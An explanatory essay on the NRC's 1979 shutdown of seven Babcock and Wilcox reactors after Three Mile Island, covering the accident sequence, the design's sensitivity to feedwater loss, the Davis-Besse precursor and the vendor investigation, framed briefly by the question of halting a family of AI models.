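# The 1979 shutdown of Babcock and Wilcox reactors after Three Mile Island, and whether an AI model family could be halted on the same logic

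## What failed at Three Mile Island, and which other reactors were of the same make?

On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted down. It remains the most serious accident in US commercial nuclear power. Over the next two months, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, brought about the shutdown of seven other reactors in five states. All seven had the same vendor, Babcock and Wilcox, and the same basic design as the damaged unit, though none had suffered core damage.

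A class-wide halt stops every unit of a type because of a fault seen in one or a few of them. AI now also raises the question of when such a halt is justified, because many models can descend from one set of weights (the numbers that training produces) or from one developer's training process. If one such model fails badly, someone has to decide whether the others should keep running, and someone needs the power to stop them. The NRC faced both problems in 1979, and its bulletins, orders and letters show how it dealt with them.

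### How a pressurized water reactor gets rid of its heat

All the plants concerned are pressurized water reactors, which use two separate circuits of water. In the first, called the primary system, large pumps drive water through the reactor core, where the fuel heats it, then through a steam generator and back to the core. The heated water leaves the core through a pipe called the hot leg and returns through another called the cold leg. This water, the primary coolant, runs at well over 500 °F, so the plant holds it at a little over 2,100 pounds per square inch (psi) to stop it from boiling.

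A tank called the pressurizer, on a branch off the hot leg, maintains that pressure. Water fills its lower part and steam fills the upper part. Electric heaters make more steam when the pressure falls, and a spray of cooler water condenses some of it when the pressure rises. Normally, the pressurizer is the only place in the primary system with a free water surface, so operators used its level to judge how much water the whole system held. The reactor vessel had no level gauge. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody saw a need for one.

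In the steam generator, the primary coolant heats the water of a second circuit through the walls of metal tubes, and that water boils. The steam spins the turbine and condenses, and a separate set of pumps returns the water to the steam generator as main feedwater. If this flow stops, the secondary side boils dry and the steam generator can no longer remove the core's heat. Babcock and Wilcox plants have less time than most before this happens because their once-through steam generators hold little water. A disturbance that begins with a loss of feedwater, or a sudden change in it, is called a feedwater transient.

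Reactors have several backups for such a disturbance. Auxiliary feedwater, which some plants call emergency feedwater, is a separate supply with its own pumps, and it should start within seconds. A reactor trip, automatic or manual, drives control rods into the core and stops the nuclear reaction. The fuel still needs cooling after a trip because radioactive material in it continues to decay, producing heat equal to several per cent of full power in the first moments and falling over hours and days. Three Mile Island 2 was rated at 2,772 megawatts of heat, so one per cent was almost 28 megawatts.

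A pilot-operated relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer. It opens at high pressure, lets steam out into a drain tank, and should close once the pressure has dropped. High pressure injection is a set of emergency pumps that can force water into the primary system while it is still at high pressure. The pumps are there for a small-break loss-of-coolant accident, in which primary coolant is lost slowly through a small opening, such as a relief valve that has failed to close.

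### The accident of 28 March 1979

The NRC compiled a first chronology within a week and sent it to utilities with its *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), dated 5 April. The chronology was preliminary and its times are approximate, but it shows what the agency believed in the weeks when it was deciding about the other plants.

At about four in the morning a pump in the secondary circuit stopped, main feedwater failed and the turbine shut down. The steam generators stopped removing heat from the primary system, so its pressure rose. The relief valve opened at 2,255 psi, three to six seconds into the event. The reactor was still running, and tripped a few seconds later when the pressure reached 2,355 psi.

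The plant had responded as intended up to this point, but then two things went wrong almost together. All three auxiliary feedwater pumps were running at pressure within half a minute, but no water reached the steam generators because someone had left the valves on the discharge side closed. The steam generators dried out over the next couple of minutes. Meanwhile, the relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell to 2,205 psi, but it stuck open. The control room instruments indicated that it was shut, so the staff did not know that steam from the primary system was pouring out of the top of the pressurizer. The plant now had a small-break loss-of-coolant accident as well as a feedwater transient.

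High pressure injection started automatically at about two minutes, when the pressure had dropped to 1,600 psi. This was the right remedy, but the operators reduced it because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The level had begun to rise after one minute and went off the top of the scale at about four. A high level suggests too much water if it is read as a measure of the whole system. The operators also wanted to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, since it needs a steam cushion to smooth out changes in pressure. They stopped one injection pump at about four and a half minutes and the second at about ten and a half.

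The pressurizer's water level was misleading because water was boiling elsewhere. Water boils at a lower temperature as pressure falls. At about six minutes, the pressure reached its low point near 1,350 psi with the hot leg at 584 °F, and coolant began to flash into steam in the pipes. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from. Pockets of steam, which the NRC called voids, pushed water towards the pressurizer and its open valve, so the gauge rose even as the total amount of water fell.

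Eight minutes into the accident, the operators found the auxiliary feedwater valves closed and opened them, and pressure in one steam generator started to recover. They restarted an injection pump at eleven or twelve minutes but ran it only intermittently after that, apparently still guided by the pressurizer level. At fifteen minutes a safety disk on the drain tank burst because the relief valve kept discharging into the tank, another sign that the valve was open. For most of the first hour the reactor coolant system stayed at around 1,015 psi and 550 °F, the boiling point of water at that pressure.

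The core survived this for as long as the reactor coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through it. But the pumps were vibrating, and the operators, fearing damage, stopped those in one loop an hour and a quarter into the accident and those in the other at an hour and forty minutes. In an intact system, coolant would have kept circulating as hot water rose and cooler water sank, but the steam pockets prevented this. The core soon began to heat up, and within fourteen minutes the hot leg temperature passed 620 °F, the top of its scale. An operator isolated the relief valve after about 2.3 hours, too late to prevent serious damage. Only in the sixteenth hour did the operators get a coolant pump running again and confirm, from the temperatures on either side of a steam generator, that water was flowing through it.

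Radioactivity escaped because the containment, the gas-tight building around the reactor, did not seal itself when high pressure injection started. The relief valve had discharged contaminated water, which an automatic pump then moved to an auxiliary building. Some of it overflowed onto the floor there and gave off radioactive gases, which left through the ventilation. The NRC later estimated that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem above the normal background, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and that the highest possible dose at the site boundary was under 100 millirem.

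The loss of feedwater started the accident, and the closed valves made its first minutes worse and more confusing. But the steam generators had water again from the eighth minute, and the core did not begin to overheat until more than an hour and a half later. According to the NRC's chronology, the core was damaged because coolant escaped and operators cut back injection and stopped the pumps. A regulator looking for the same danger at other reactors would therefore have to ask how easily a feedwater problem could lead to a loss of coolant, and whether operators would recognise that loss when it happened.

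### Vendor, licensee and regulator

The vendor, the licensee and the NRC share responsibility for a US nuclear plant. The vendor designs and supplies the reactor system: the vessel, the primary piping, the steam generators, the pressurizer and much of the control equipment. The licensee is the utility that holds the operating licence, runs the plant, employs the operators and answers to the NRC for what they do. At Three Mile Island the licensee was Metropolitan Edison. The NRC grants the licence, inspects the plant, and can change the licence's terms or suspend it.

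Other firms also design and build parts of a nuclear plant. For Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1, one of the seven sister plants, the NRC's digest of reactors lists Babcock and Wilcox as supplier of the reactor system and Bechtel, an engineering company, as designer and builder of the rest. The engineering company was generally responsible for the auxiliary, or backup, feedwater system. Two plants with the same reactor supplier could therefore have nearly identical primary systems but rather different auxiliary feedwater systems, which complicates any claim that a fault in one plant must be present in the other.

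The failures at Unit 2 involved both the licensee and the vendor, Babcock and Wilcox. The NRC listed six "potential human, design and mechanical failures" in its April bulletin. The licensee was responsible for keeping the auxiliary feedwater valves open, and their closure was a lapse at one plant. The pressurizer level could rise while steam formed elsewhere because of the layout of the primary system, which the vendor designed. Whether operators understood that behaviour depended on both companies, because vendors provided training and technical guidance while licensees wrote the procedures and ran the shifts.

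The NRC's first formal step was *Bulletin 79-05* (1979), which it sent to licensees on 1 April, four days after the accident. A bulletin is a letter from the agency's Office of Inspection and Enforcement that tells licensees to take certain actions and report back. In this one the NRC cited "apparent generic applicability at operating Babcock and Wilcox reactors", but acknowledged that some aspects might apply more widely and that it had not yet determined the specific causes. Utilities with an operating Babcock and Wilcox plant had ten days to review the accident, their own past transients, their procedures and the positions of their safety valves. The NRC sent the bulletin to all other reactors, including those under construction, for information only. The agency had therefore singled out one vendor's operating plants before it knew exactly what had happened, but it required only reviews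 and responses from them until the shutdown orders in May.

### The seven operating units, and why some letters speak of nine

The table lists the five utilities that held the licences for the seven reactors in 1979; some of the plants have since changed owners. Thermal power is the heat the licence allowed the core to produce. Only about a third of it becomes electricity. The NRC digest lists Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 1 at 2,568 megawatts of heat and 833 megawatts of electricity.

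| Unit | State | Licensee in 1979 | Thermal power (megawatts) | Operating licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oconee 1 | South Carolina | Duke Power | 2,568 | February 1973 |
| Oconee 2 | South Carolina | Duke Power | 2,568 | October 1973 |
| Oconee 3 | South Carolina | Duke Power | 2,568 | July 1974 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 | Arkansas | Arkansas Power & Light | 2,568 | May 1974 |
| Rancho Seco | California | Sacramento Municipal Utility District | 2,772 | August 1974 |
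| Crystal River 3 | Florida | Florida Power Corporation | about 2,450 | December 1976 |
| Davis-Besse 1 | Ohio | Toledo Edison | 2,772 | April 1977 |

The oldest of these plants had been licensed for a little over six years and the newest for not quite two. If all seven converted heat into electricity at about the same rate as the Arkansas unit, they could together supply close to 6,000 megawatts. The 1979 edition of *Nuclear power plant operating experience* covers 67 licensed plants, 41 of them pressurized water reactors. The seven units equal about a tenth of that total and a sixth of the pressurized water reactors. These shares are approximate because the report leaves out plants that had generated too little power for a meaningful analysis.

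Utilities that lost one of these reactors, or bought power from a neighbour that did, had reason to worry about the summer, when demand for electricity peaks. The president of the Mississippi Power & Light Company raised this concern in a telegram, which Senator Thad Cochran forwarded to the NRC on 4 May. The telegram gave the number of operating Babcock and Wilcox plants as nine. In its reply, the NRC (1979) counted seven and dealt with the two units at Three Mile Island separately. The telegram's figure very probably included those two.

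The NRC treated the two Three Mile Island reactors differently from the seven other Babcock and Wilcox reactors. The accident had wrecked Unit 2, and on 20 July the NRC suspended the authority to operate it. The seven could restart once the director of the NRC's reactor office found that each had made the immediate changes the agency required. Unit 1 was of the same make and had suffered no accident, but it had to stay shut until the commissioners themselves decided otherwise, after a public hearing.

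## What made these reactors react differently to a loss of feedwater?

Every pressurized water reactor loses its main feedwater now and then, and its designers plan for it. The NRC's concern was that Babcock and Wilcox plants had less margin when this happened. In the NRC's *Order* of May 1979 to Florida Power Corporation, the licensee of Crystal River 3, the agency called reactors of this make "unusually sensitive to certain off-normal transient conditions originating in the secondary system". It blamed five features of the design:

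- The steam generators hold little water on the secondary side.
- A feedwater upset does not trip the reactor directly.
- The plant relies on an integrated control system to regulate feedwater.
- The relief valve opens before the reactor trips.
- The steam generators sit low relative to the reactor vessel, which weakens natural circulation.

The comparison was with the two other American vendors of pressurized water reactors, Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering.

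### A steam generator with little water in it

The once-through steam generator is a tall, upright cylinder packed with straight tubes. Reactor coolant enters at the top, flows down inside the tubes and leaves at the bottom. Feedwater enters the shell a little above the middle, runs down a gap along the wall to the bottom, and then rises between the tubes. All of it turns to steam well before it reaches the top, and the upper part of the tubes heats that steam further. According to the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactor B&W Technology Crosstraining Course Manual* (2011), the steam leaves at 35 °F or more above its boiling point.

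Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering bent their steam generator tubes into an upside-down U and submerged them in a pool of water. Only about a quarter of the water boils on each pass past the tubes, and separators above them return the rest to the pool. When feedwater stops, the water level has to fall a long way before much of the tube surface is dry. Until then, the steam generator removes heat almost as well as before.

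A once-through steam generator has no such reserve, and the amount of water in it directly controls how much heat it removes. The manual explains this with the standard equation for a heat exchanger:

Q = U × A × ΔT

Q is the rate of heat transfer, A the area of the tubes, ΔT the temperature difference between the reactor coolant and the boiling water, and U a coefficient for how easily heat crosses the tube wall. The area is fixed, and above 15 per cent power the temperature difference hardly changes. A change in heat removal therefore has to come from U, which is large where water wets the tubes and small where they touch only steam. The wet zone covers about 60 per cent of the tube length at full power and about 10 per cent at 15 per cent power. Its length rises and falls with the amount of feedwater.

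In normal operation this is an advantage, because the turbine gets dry steam at a steady pressure and the plant can change its output without changing the average temperature of the reactor coolant. But when feedwater fails, the wet zone starts to shrink at once, heat builds up in the primary system, and its pressure rises within seconds.

These reactors are also sensitive to too much feedwater, which lengthens the wet zone and chills the reactor coolant. The coolant shrinks, so pressure and pressurizer level both fall, which can look like a leak on the control room instruments. NRC staff later addressed this overcooling under *Task II.E.5*. They concluded that changes designed for Midland, a Babcock and Wilcox plant in Michigan that never went into service as a reactor, would make overcooling rarer and milder, and they recommended similar changes at the operating plants.

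Operators could not simply keep more water in the steam generator. Incoming feedwater is cold, and it draws in steam through a gap around the tube bundle, called the aspirating port, which heats it to boiling point. If the water level rises to that gap, feedwater can run back through it onto the hot tubes. The control system therefore limits feedwater once the level reaches a set height. In *Issue 100 Once Through Steam Generator Level*, the NRC examined how such a backflow would affect the tubes and found the effects within design limits, but the position of the gap still caps the useful water level.

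### How long the water lasts

A short calculation shows how much the missing pool matters. The time to boil a steam generator dry is roughly the mass of water multiplied by its latent heat (the energy that turns a kilogram of boiling water into steam), divided by the rate at which heat arrives:

t = m × h / Q

Consider two hypothetical reactors with the same thermal power as Three Mile Island 2, 2,772 megawatts. The first has two once-through steam generators that together hold 100,000 pounds of water, or about 45,400 kilograms. The second has U-tube steam generators that hold three times as much. Both masses are round figures for illustration and do not describe a particular plant. At a steam pressure of around 1,000 psi, the latent heat of water is about 1.5 megajoules per kilogram, and a megawatt is one megajoule per second.

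If neither reactor trips, the once-through steam generators boil dry in about 25 seconds, because boiling off their water takes 68,000 megajoules and the reactor supplies 2,772 every second. The U-tube steam generators take about 74 seconds.

If both reactors trip ten seconds after the feedwater stops, those ten seconds at full power use up 27,700 megajoules. The fuel and coolant also give up stored heat to the steam generators as they cool over the next minute. Another ten seconds of full power is a fair rough allowance for this heat. After that, only decay heat remains, which the calculation takes as a constant 4 per cent of full power, or 111 megawatts.

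| | Once-through plant | U-tube plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed water on the secondary side | 100,000 lb | 300,000 lb |
| Heat needed to boil all of it | 68,000 MJ | 204,000 MJ |
| Time to boil dry with no reactor trip | 25 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Heat absorbed from the ten seconds before the trip and from stored heat | 55,400 MJ | 55,400 MJ |
| Time to boil dry with a trip at ten seconds | about 2 minutes | about 22 minutes |

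The once-through plant has a third as much water as the other plant, but the other plant's water lasts about eleven times as long. Both plants must first remove the same amount of heat, made up of the heat produced before the trip and the stored heat. This uses four-fifths of the water in the once-through plant and little more than a quarter in the other, leaving only the rest to absorb decay heat.

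The calculation assumes that all the heat goes into boiling, although some of it warms the primary system, and that the tubes transfer heat perfectly until the water is gone. It also ignores the heat that the reactor coolant pumps add. Decay heat is above 4 per cent in the first seconds and well below it after twenty minutes, so the calculated time for the U-tube plant is probably too short. The time for the once-through plant is sensitive to the assumed mass of water, and a tenth more would make it about three minutes. It agrees with the NRC's chronology of the accident, in which the steam generators at Three Mile Island dried out over a couple of minutes, but this is only a loose check because the inputs are round numbers.

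The operators at Three Mile Island discovered after eight minutes that the auxiliary feedwater valves were closed. By this estimate, a U-tube plant of the same power would still have had most of its remaining water then, so leaving the valves closed would have been far less serious.

### No direct trip from the feedwater system

Each second at full power boils off about 4,000 pounds of water, so the timing of the reactor trip matters a great deal. In a Babcock and Wilcox plant of 1979, a loss of feedwater did not trip the reactor directly. The protection system responded to conditions in the primary system, and after a loss of feedwater, pressure was usually the first to go outside its limits. The reactor shut down only after the steam generators had started to fail and the coolant had heated up and expanded.

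Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering reactors tripped when the water in a steam generator ran low. Except at low power, they also tripped when the turbine shut down, which usually happens in a serious feedwater failure. Engineers call these secondary-side signals anticipatory because they shut the reactor down before the upset has much effect on the primary system.

Babcock and Wilcox left these trips out so that its plants could survive a turbine shutdown or a partial loss of feedwater by cutting power quickly, without a full reactor trip, and return to service sooner. The utility lost little generation when this worked, but if feedwater failed completely, the reactor's last seconds at high power boiled away water that the plant could not replace.

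At Three Mile Island the turbine shut down almost as soon as the feedwater failed. If the turbine shutdown had immediately tripped the reactor, the steam generators of the once-through plant in the calculation would have taken about six minutes to boil dry instead of two. Operators would have had three times as long to notice the closed valves, but still less than the eight minutes they took.

A prompt trip also reduces the reactor's heat to a level that auxiliary feedwater can remove. In Issue 100, the NRC listed the steam generators' design conditions, which included a flow of 1,750 gallons a minute of water at 40 °F, starting 30 seconds after a loss of main feedwater. Heating and boiling that flow would absorb about 300 megawatts, which is more than twice the decay heat in the calculation but only about 11 per cent of full power.

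### One control system for reactor, feedwater and turbine

The integrated control system converts a demand for electricity into simultaneous, matching demands on the turbine valves, the feedwater pumps and valves, and the reactor's control rods. If one of the three cannot keep up, the system adjusts the other two to match. A once-through steam generator needs this kind of coordination because its feedwater flow has to match reactor power closely from moment to moment. The flow determines how much heat the generator removes, and the generator holds little water to absorb an error.

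The system also works differently at low and high power. Below 15 per cent power, according to the NRC manual, it holds the steam generators at a minimum water level, and the average coolant temperature rises with power. Above 15 per cent, it holds the average coolant temperature steady and lets the amount of water in the steam generators vary.

The other two vendors kept their controls more separate. In a typical Westinghouse plant, each steam generator has its own feedwater controller, which compares the water level, the steam flowing out and the feedwater flowing in. Another control moves the rods to keep the coolant at the right temperature. These controls affect one another through the plant, since a change in steam flow alters the coolant temperature and the rods then respond. Each steam generator holds a large pool of water, so a mismatch lasting a few seconds does little harm.

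If the integrated control system received a false signal or lost part of its power supply, that one fault could change both feedwater flow and reactor power. In a plant with separate controls, the same fault would more likely upset one of them and leave the others to compensate. The integrated system could also control emergency feedwater, Crystal River's name for its auxiliary supply, so a fault could disturb the main feedwater and then interfere with its backup. The NRC required Florida Power to write procedures for starting and controlling emergency feedwater independently of the system.

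The reactors' reliance on one control system was plain from the design, but nobody could yet tell the NRC precisely how likely such faults were. When the agency issued the order, the size of the risk was a matter of judgement, and Babcock and Wilcox was still working on a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic study of how each part of a system can fail and what follows.

### A relief valve set to open before the reactor tripped

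As pressure rose at Three Mile Island 2, the relief valve opened 100 psi below the reactor's trip point. The vendor wanted to avoid reactor trips, and in a mild upset the valve could release enough steam to keep the pressure below the trip point while the control system reduced power.

In a complete loss of feedwater, the pressure rose past both the setting that opened the relief valve and the setting that tripped the reactor. Opening the valve therefore did not prevent a trip, and the valve still had to close afterwards, which it failed to do at Three Mile Island.

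The order's wording makes the contrast with other vendors look simpler than it was. Westinghouse plants typically had their relief valves set at 2,335 psi and their high-pressure trip at 2,385 psi, so their valves would also open before the reactor tripped on high pressure. But a Westinghouse reactor would normally have tripped already, on low steam generator level or on the turbine shutdown, and it held more water, which slowed the rise in pressure. Combustion Engineering set its relief valves to open at about the same pressure that tripped the reactor. The Babcock and Wilcox valve was a greater hazard mainly because little in the plant would keep the pressure from rising high enough to open it.

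The expected number of stuck-open valves per year is the number of openings per year multiplied by the chance that the valve sticks on any one opening. A utility can reduce this number by installing a valve that is less likely to stick or by making the valve open less often. The NRC took the second approach in a bulletin issued before the shutdown orders, which had licensees lower the pressure at which the reactor tripped and raise the pressure at which the valve opened.

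### Steam generators placed low

Once the reactor coolant pumps stop, only natural circulation moves water through the core. Water in the hot leg is lighter than water in the cold leg, and the difference in weight drives the flow. The driving pressure is

Δp = (ρ_cold − ρ_hot) × g × H

where ρ is the density of the water in each leg, g is the acceleration of gravity, and H is the height of the place where the coolant loses its heat above the place where it gains it. With water at 600 °F on one side and 550 °F on the other, ten feet of height gives only about a quarter of a psi. The reactor coolant pumps supply many times that. The flow can still carry decay heat away, but it has little force to spare, and halving the height halves the force.

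Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering placed their steam generators well above the core. In most Babcock and Wilcox plants they stand largely beside the reactor vessel, so H is smaller. Of the seven, only Davis-Besse did not share this weakness, because its steam generators are higher, in a "raised-loop" arrangement. It did have the other four features.

The designers had partly compensated for the low position by spraying auxiliary feedwater directly onto the tubes near the top of the steam generator. The coolant then loses its heat higher up, which increases H. According to the NRC manual, this is the purpose of the arrangement. But a plant that loses both main and auxiliary feedwater loses this help with circulation as well as its means of removing heat.

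Steam in the primary system can also block the flow of coolant. Coolant enters a once-through steam generator at the top, so the hot leg rises to a high bend before turning down into the generator. Steam collects in that bend and can break the column of water, as it did in the accident. Greater height would have strengthened the flow in an intact system, but it probably would not have pushed water past so much steam. NRC staff later examined the same blockage as a consequence of overcooling, which can lower the pressure enough for steam to form. The NRC pursued the issue with the B&W Owners' Group, an association of the utilities that ran these reactors.

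### What this asked of the operators

The NRC concluded that these features made the plants rely more heavily than other pressurized water reactors on auxiliary feedwater, the integrated control system and emergency core cooling, which includes high pressure injection. It said this reliance placed "a large burden on the plant operators" when any of those systems behaved abnormally during an ordinary transient.

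The argument about time is persuasive, although the agency did not quantify the burden on operators and the order contains no study of how operators at different makes of plant performed. In the first two minutes after a loss of feedwater, the crew of a Babcock and Wilcox plant had to check that the reactor had tripped, that auxiliary feedwater was reaching both steam generators, and that the relief valve had closed. If the control system had failed, they also had to regulate the feedwater by hand, because too little would dry out the steam generators and too much would chill the reactor. A crew with U-tube steam generators had to make the same checks, but had perhaps twenty minutes before a feedwater mistake left the generators dry.

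Instruments did not always show operators whether emergency feedwater was flowing to each steam generator. Florida Power still had to add a way to verify this flow from its control room, and the NRC let it do so after restart.

All seven reactors depended heavily on prompt auxiliary feedwater, but their systems for supplying it differed, so some crews had more reliable equipment than others. The plants' design was a separate matter from whether their operating records justified treating all seven alike.

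## Was the evidence good enough to single out one vendor?

The design explains why a Babcock and Wilcox plant should cope worse than others with a loss of feedwater. Whether these plants had in fact done worse is a separate matter, and it depends on their operating records. The expected number of accidents like Three Mile Island, per plant and year, is roughly a product of four terms:

R = f × p_open × p_stick × p_miss

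Here f is the number of feedwater transients a plant has in a year, p_open the chance that such a transient opens the relief valve, p_stick the chance that the valve then fails to close, and p_miss the chance that the crew does not stop the loss of coolant in time. The NRC's argument from design was mainly about p_open and p_miss. In the spring of 1979 the agency had a usable count of feedwater transients, but that count measures only f. For the other terms it had one well-documented earlier event and some warnings it had not acted on.

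### Davis-Besse, 24 September 1977

Eighteen months before the accident, Davis-Besse went through much of the same sequence. The plant had held its licence for five months. At 9:34 p.m. the reactor was producing 263 megawatts of heat, or 9.5 per cent of full power. The turbine was making no electricity, so the steam went straight to the condenser.

The trouble began in the steam and feedwater rupture control system, which shuts off the lines to a steam generator when it detects a broken pipe. Half of the system tripped on a false signal and interrupted the feedwater. Pressure rose in the primary system, and the relief valve opened but failed to close. Its control circuit was missing a relay, according to the NRC's later catalogue of accident precursors. A third fault, in the turbine governor of an auxiliary feedwater pump, affected the supply to the second steam generator.

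By the NRC's figures, primary system pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes. Steam formed in the coolant pipes and pushed up the pressurizer level, and the crew cut back high pressure injection, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, describes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* an event that began almost exactly as the later accident did. After about twenty minutes, his crew worked out that the relief valve was open, and they closed the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

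| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island 2, 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor power at the start | 9.5 per cent | close to full power |
| Auxiliary feedwater | one pump's governor faulty | none for eight minutes |
| Relief valve | stuck open | stuck open |
| High pressure injection | crew cut it back | crew cut it back |
| Time until the crew isolated the relief valve | about 21 minutes | about 2.3 hours |
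| Core damage | none | severe |

Low power gave the Davis-Besse crew a large margin. If decay heat is again taken as 4 per cent of the power before the trip, the core was producing about 10 megawatts, enough to boil off about 7 kilograms of water a second. A plant like Three Mile Island 2 at full power would have produced 111 megawatts and boiled off 74 kilograms a second. The actual heat at Davis-Besse was probably lower, because a core that has run for only a few months holds less of the radioactive material that keeps producing heat. The crew also found the open valve in less than a sixth of the time it took at Three Mile Island. Either difference alone might have saved the core, and nobody can tell from this one event which did.

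Toledo Edison reported the failed valve to the NRC's Chicago office, which passed the news on in a preliminary notice, *Loss of Reactor Coolant Pressure* (1977). But a missing relay looks like a fault in one component at one plant, fixed by installing the relay. The problem that could recur at other plants was the crew's reaction to the pressurizer level.

Davis-Besse showed, before the accident at Three Mile Island, that the sequence was physically possible in the Babcock and Wilcox design and that a trained crew could misread it. But it is weak evidence of how often the sequence would occur. The two such sequences, at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, occurred in about 36 reactor-years, counting every Babcock and Wilcox unit from the date of its licence. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere between one in 5 and one in 150 reactor-years.

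### Three people who saw part of it coming

Bert Dunn managed the group at Babcock and Wilcox that analysed emergency core cooling. In February 1978 he wrote to colleagues that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection too early, and that the same actions at full power, with a core that had been in use longer, would quite possibly have uncovered the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers when it was safe to stop the pumps. Another department worried that continued injection would fill the pressurizer completely. When the accident happened, the question was still unsettled and the utilities had not received the advice.

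Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, calculated how Babcock and Wilcox reactors would behave in a very small loss-of-coolant accident. The Authority had ordered reactors of this make for its Bellefonte site in Alabama. Michelson concluded that the pressurizer could appear full while the rest of the system was losing water, and that this might lead operators to cut back injection. The Authority sent his analysis to the vendor in the spring of 1978.

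James Creswell, an NRC regional inspector who covered Davis-Besse, thought that the plant's transients, including the one of September 1977, raised questions that neither the utility nor the vendor had answered. He pressed the point through ordinary channels for about a year, then took it to two commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

All three men wrote about Babcock and Wilcox plants, which supports the NRC's choice. But their main technical point, that the pressurizer level can mislead operators, applies to any pressurized water reactor. Dunn's remedy, a clear rule for when to stop injection, would have helped crews at every make of plant. Only Creswell's complaint was tied closely to the record of one vendor's reactors.

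### The investigation of the vendor

If Babcock and Wilcox had known of a defect and kept quiet, that would have been a further reason to treat its plants differently, since the NRC relied on the company's own analyses. The NRC investigated this in the autumn of 1979, months after the shutdown, so its findings could not have influenced the orders. Internal memos that the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island had obtained by subpoena prompted the investigation. The memos concerned two gaps in the company's safety analyses and were separate from Dunn's warnings of February 1978.

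The NRC's interim report, *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* (1980), is named after the federal rule that requires nuclear suppliers to report substantial safety hazards. The events it covers began in November 1978, when Toledo Edison asked whether Davis-Besse could lower a steam generator water level setting from 10 feet to 3. A Babcock and Wilcox engineer found that the original accident analysis assumed 32 feet. He could find only preliminary studies, and no formal analysis, for the 10 feet that the plant was using. Colleagues then noticed that the formal analysis of small-break accidents also did not cover cases where the reactor coolant pumps keep running.

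Several employees wrote memos urging the company to do the missing work. Some also suggested telling neither the NRC nor Toledo Edison. Lucius Cartin, who wrote one of these memos in December 1978, told the investigator that the NRC might demand the analyses at short notice, and might shut plants down or limit their power if the company could not produce them. Telling the utility would have amounted to telling the NRC, because licensees had stricter reporting duties than vendors. The employees all said they had seen no safety hazard, two of them under oath, and that they wanted to avoid an overreaction to a technicality. Much of their confidence came from Dunn, who considered both conditions safe. Raymond Lukin, the service manager for Davis-Besse, said Dunn's assurances had given him "a warm glow". He also said that after Three Mile Island he would certainly have filed a safety concern on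 the same facts.

The company's procedure may have discouraged reports. An employee who suspected a hazard filed a form called a preliminary safety concern. Before the accident, the company received about twenty a year, and one in five proved reportable. Henry Bailey, a licensing engineer, thought people held back because the form might end up in the NRC's public document room.

Dunn's judgement about the pumps turned out to be incomplete. A company analysis of January 1979, for a larger reactor design, had shown that running pumps make the system lose water faster, but that the steam they drive through the core keeps the metal cladding of the fuel below 670 °F. In May another engineer, Charles Parks, asked what would happen if the pumps ran for a while and then stopped. In the January case, about 550 cubic feet of water would be left in the reactor vessel after ten minutes. The space below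 the core holds about 900 cubic feet, so the core would be dry. Parks calculated by hand that once the pumps stopped, the cladding would heat up by 300 to 400 °F a minute. At the lower rate, it would go from 700 °F to the regulatory limit of 2,200 °F in five minutes.

On 5 July the company told the NRC that stopping the pumps late would have unacceptable results for a range of small breaks. Something close to this had already happened at Three Mile Island when the operators stopped the last pumps. So the engineers who called the case with the pumps running the milder one were right only if the pumps never stopped.

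The interim report contains no finding that the vendor broke the rule, and it leaves the investigation pending. The memos establish that staff discussed keeping unfinished safety work from the regulator, which is a fair reason to trust a vendor's assurances less, but not that these reactors had a concealed defect unique to them. The NRC's bulletins of 26 July on the pump problem also covered Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants.

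### Counting feedwater transients

The NRC staff compiled its case on feedwater in NUREG-0560, a generic assessment of feedwater transients in Babcock and Wilcox plants. On 11 June, Grimes (1979) used *Generic Letter 79-22* to send it to all power reactor licensees for their information. By then, a member of the staff had objected to how his colleagues were comparing the vendors.

The numbers came from licensee event reports, which utilities file when something at a plant meets certain criteria. In *Frequency of Occurrence of Feedwater Transients*, a one-page memo dated 7 May, Newton Anderson (1979), a senior reactor safety engineer at the agency, argued that a feedwater transient would appear in these reports only if it led to a violation of the plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence. He thought the design of Babcock and Wilcox plants would make them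 cross these limits more often than other plants. A count of reports would then make their feedwater systems look less reliable than they were.

Suppose, for illustration, that every plant has two feedwater transients a year, and that half of them violate a limit at Babcock and Wilcox plants but only a quarter do elsewhere. The reports would show one event a year at each Babcock and Wilcox plant and one every two years at each of the others. This bias would make Babcock and Wilcox's feedwater systems seem to fail twice as often as the others, even though the actual failure rates were the same.

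Anderson therefore made his own count from the "gray book", the NRC's regular compilation of operating data. He counted the forced shutdowns from March 1978 to March 1979 that a feedwater malfunction had started or contributed to, leaving out planned shutdowns for repairs.

| Vendor | Plants | Feedwater transients | Per plant per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babcock and Wilcox | 9 | 27 | 3.00 |
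| Westinghouse | 24 | 44 | 1.83 |
| Combustion Engineering | 7 | 13 | 1.85 |

Anderson described the Babcock and Wilcox frequency as "not appreciably higher (about 60%)" and suggested that the plants' relative newness might account for part of the gap. New plants tend to have more shutdowns while their staff find and fix faults. The nine units include both at Three Mile Island, and Unit 2 received its licence only in February 1978, so almost all of the year he studied fell in its first months of operation. His memo has no figures for individual plants, so readers cannot recalculate the frequency without Unit 2.

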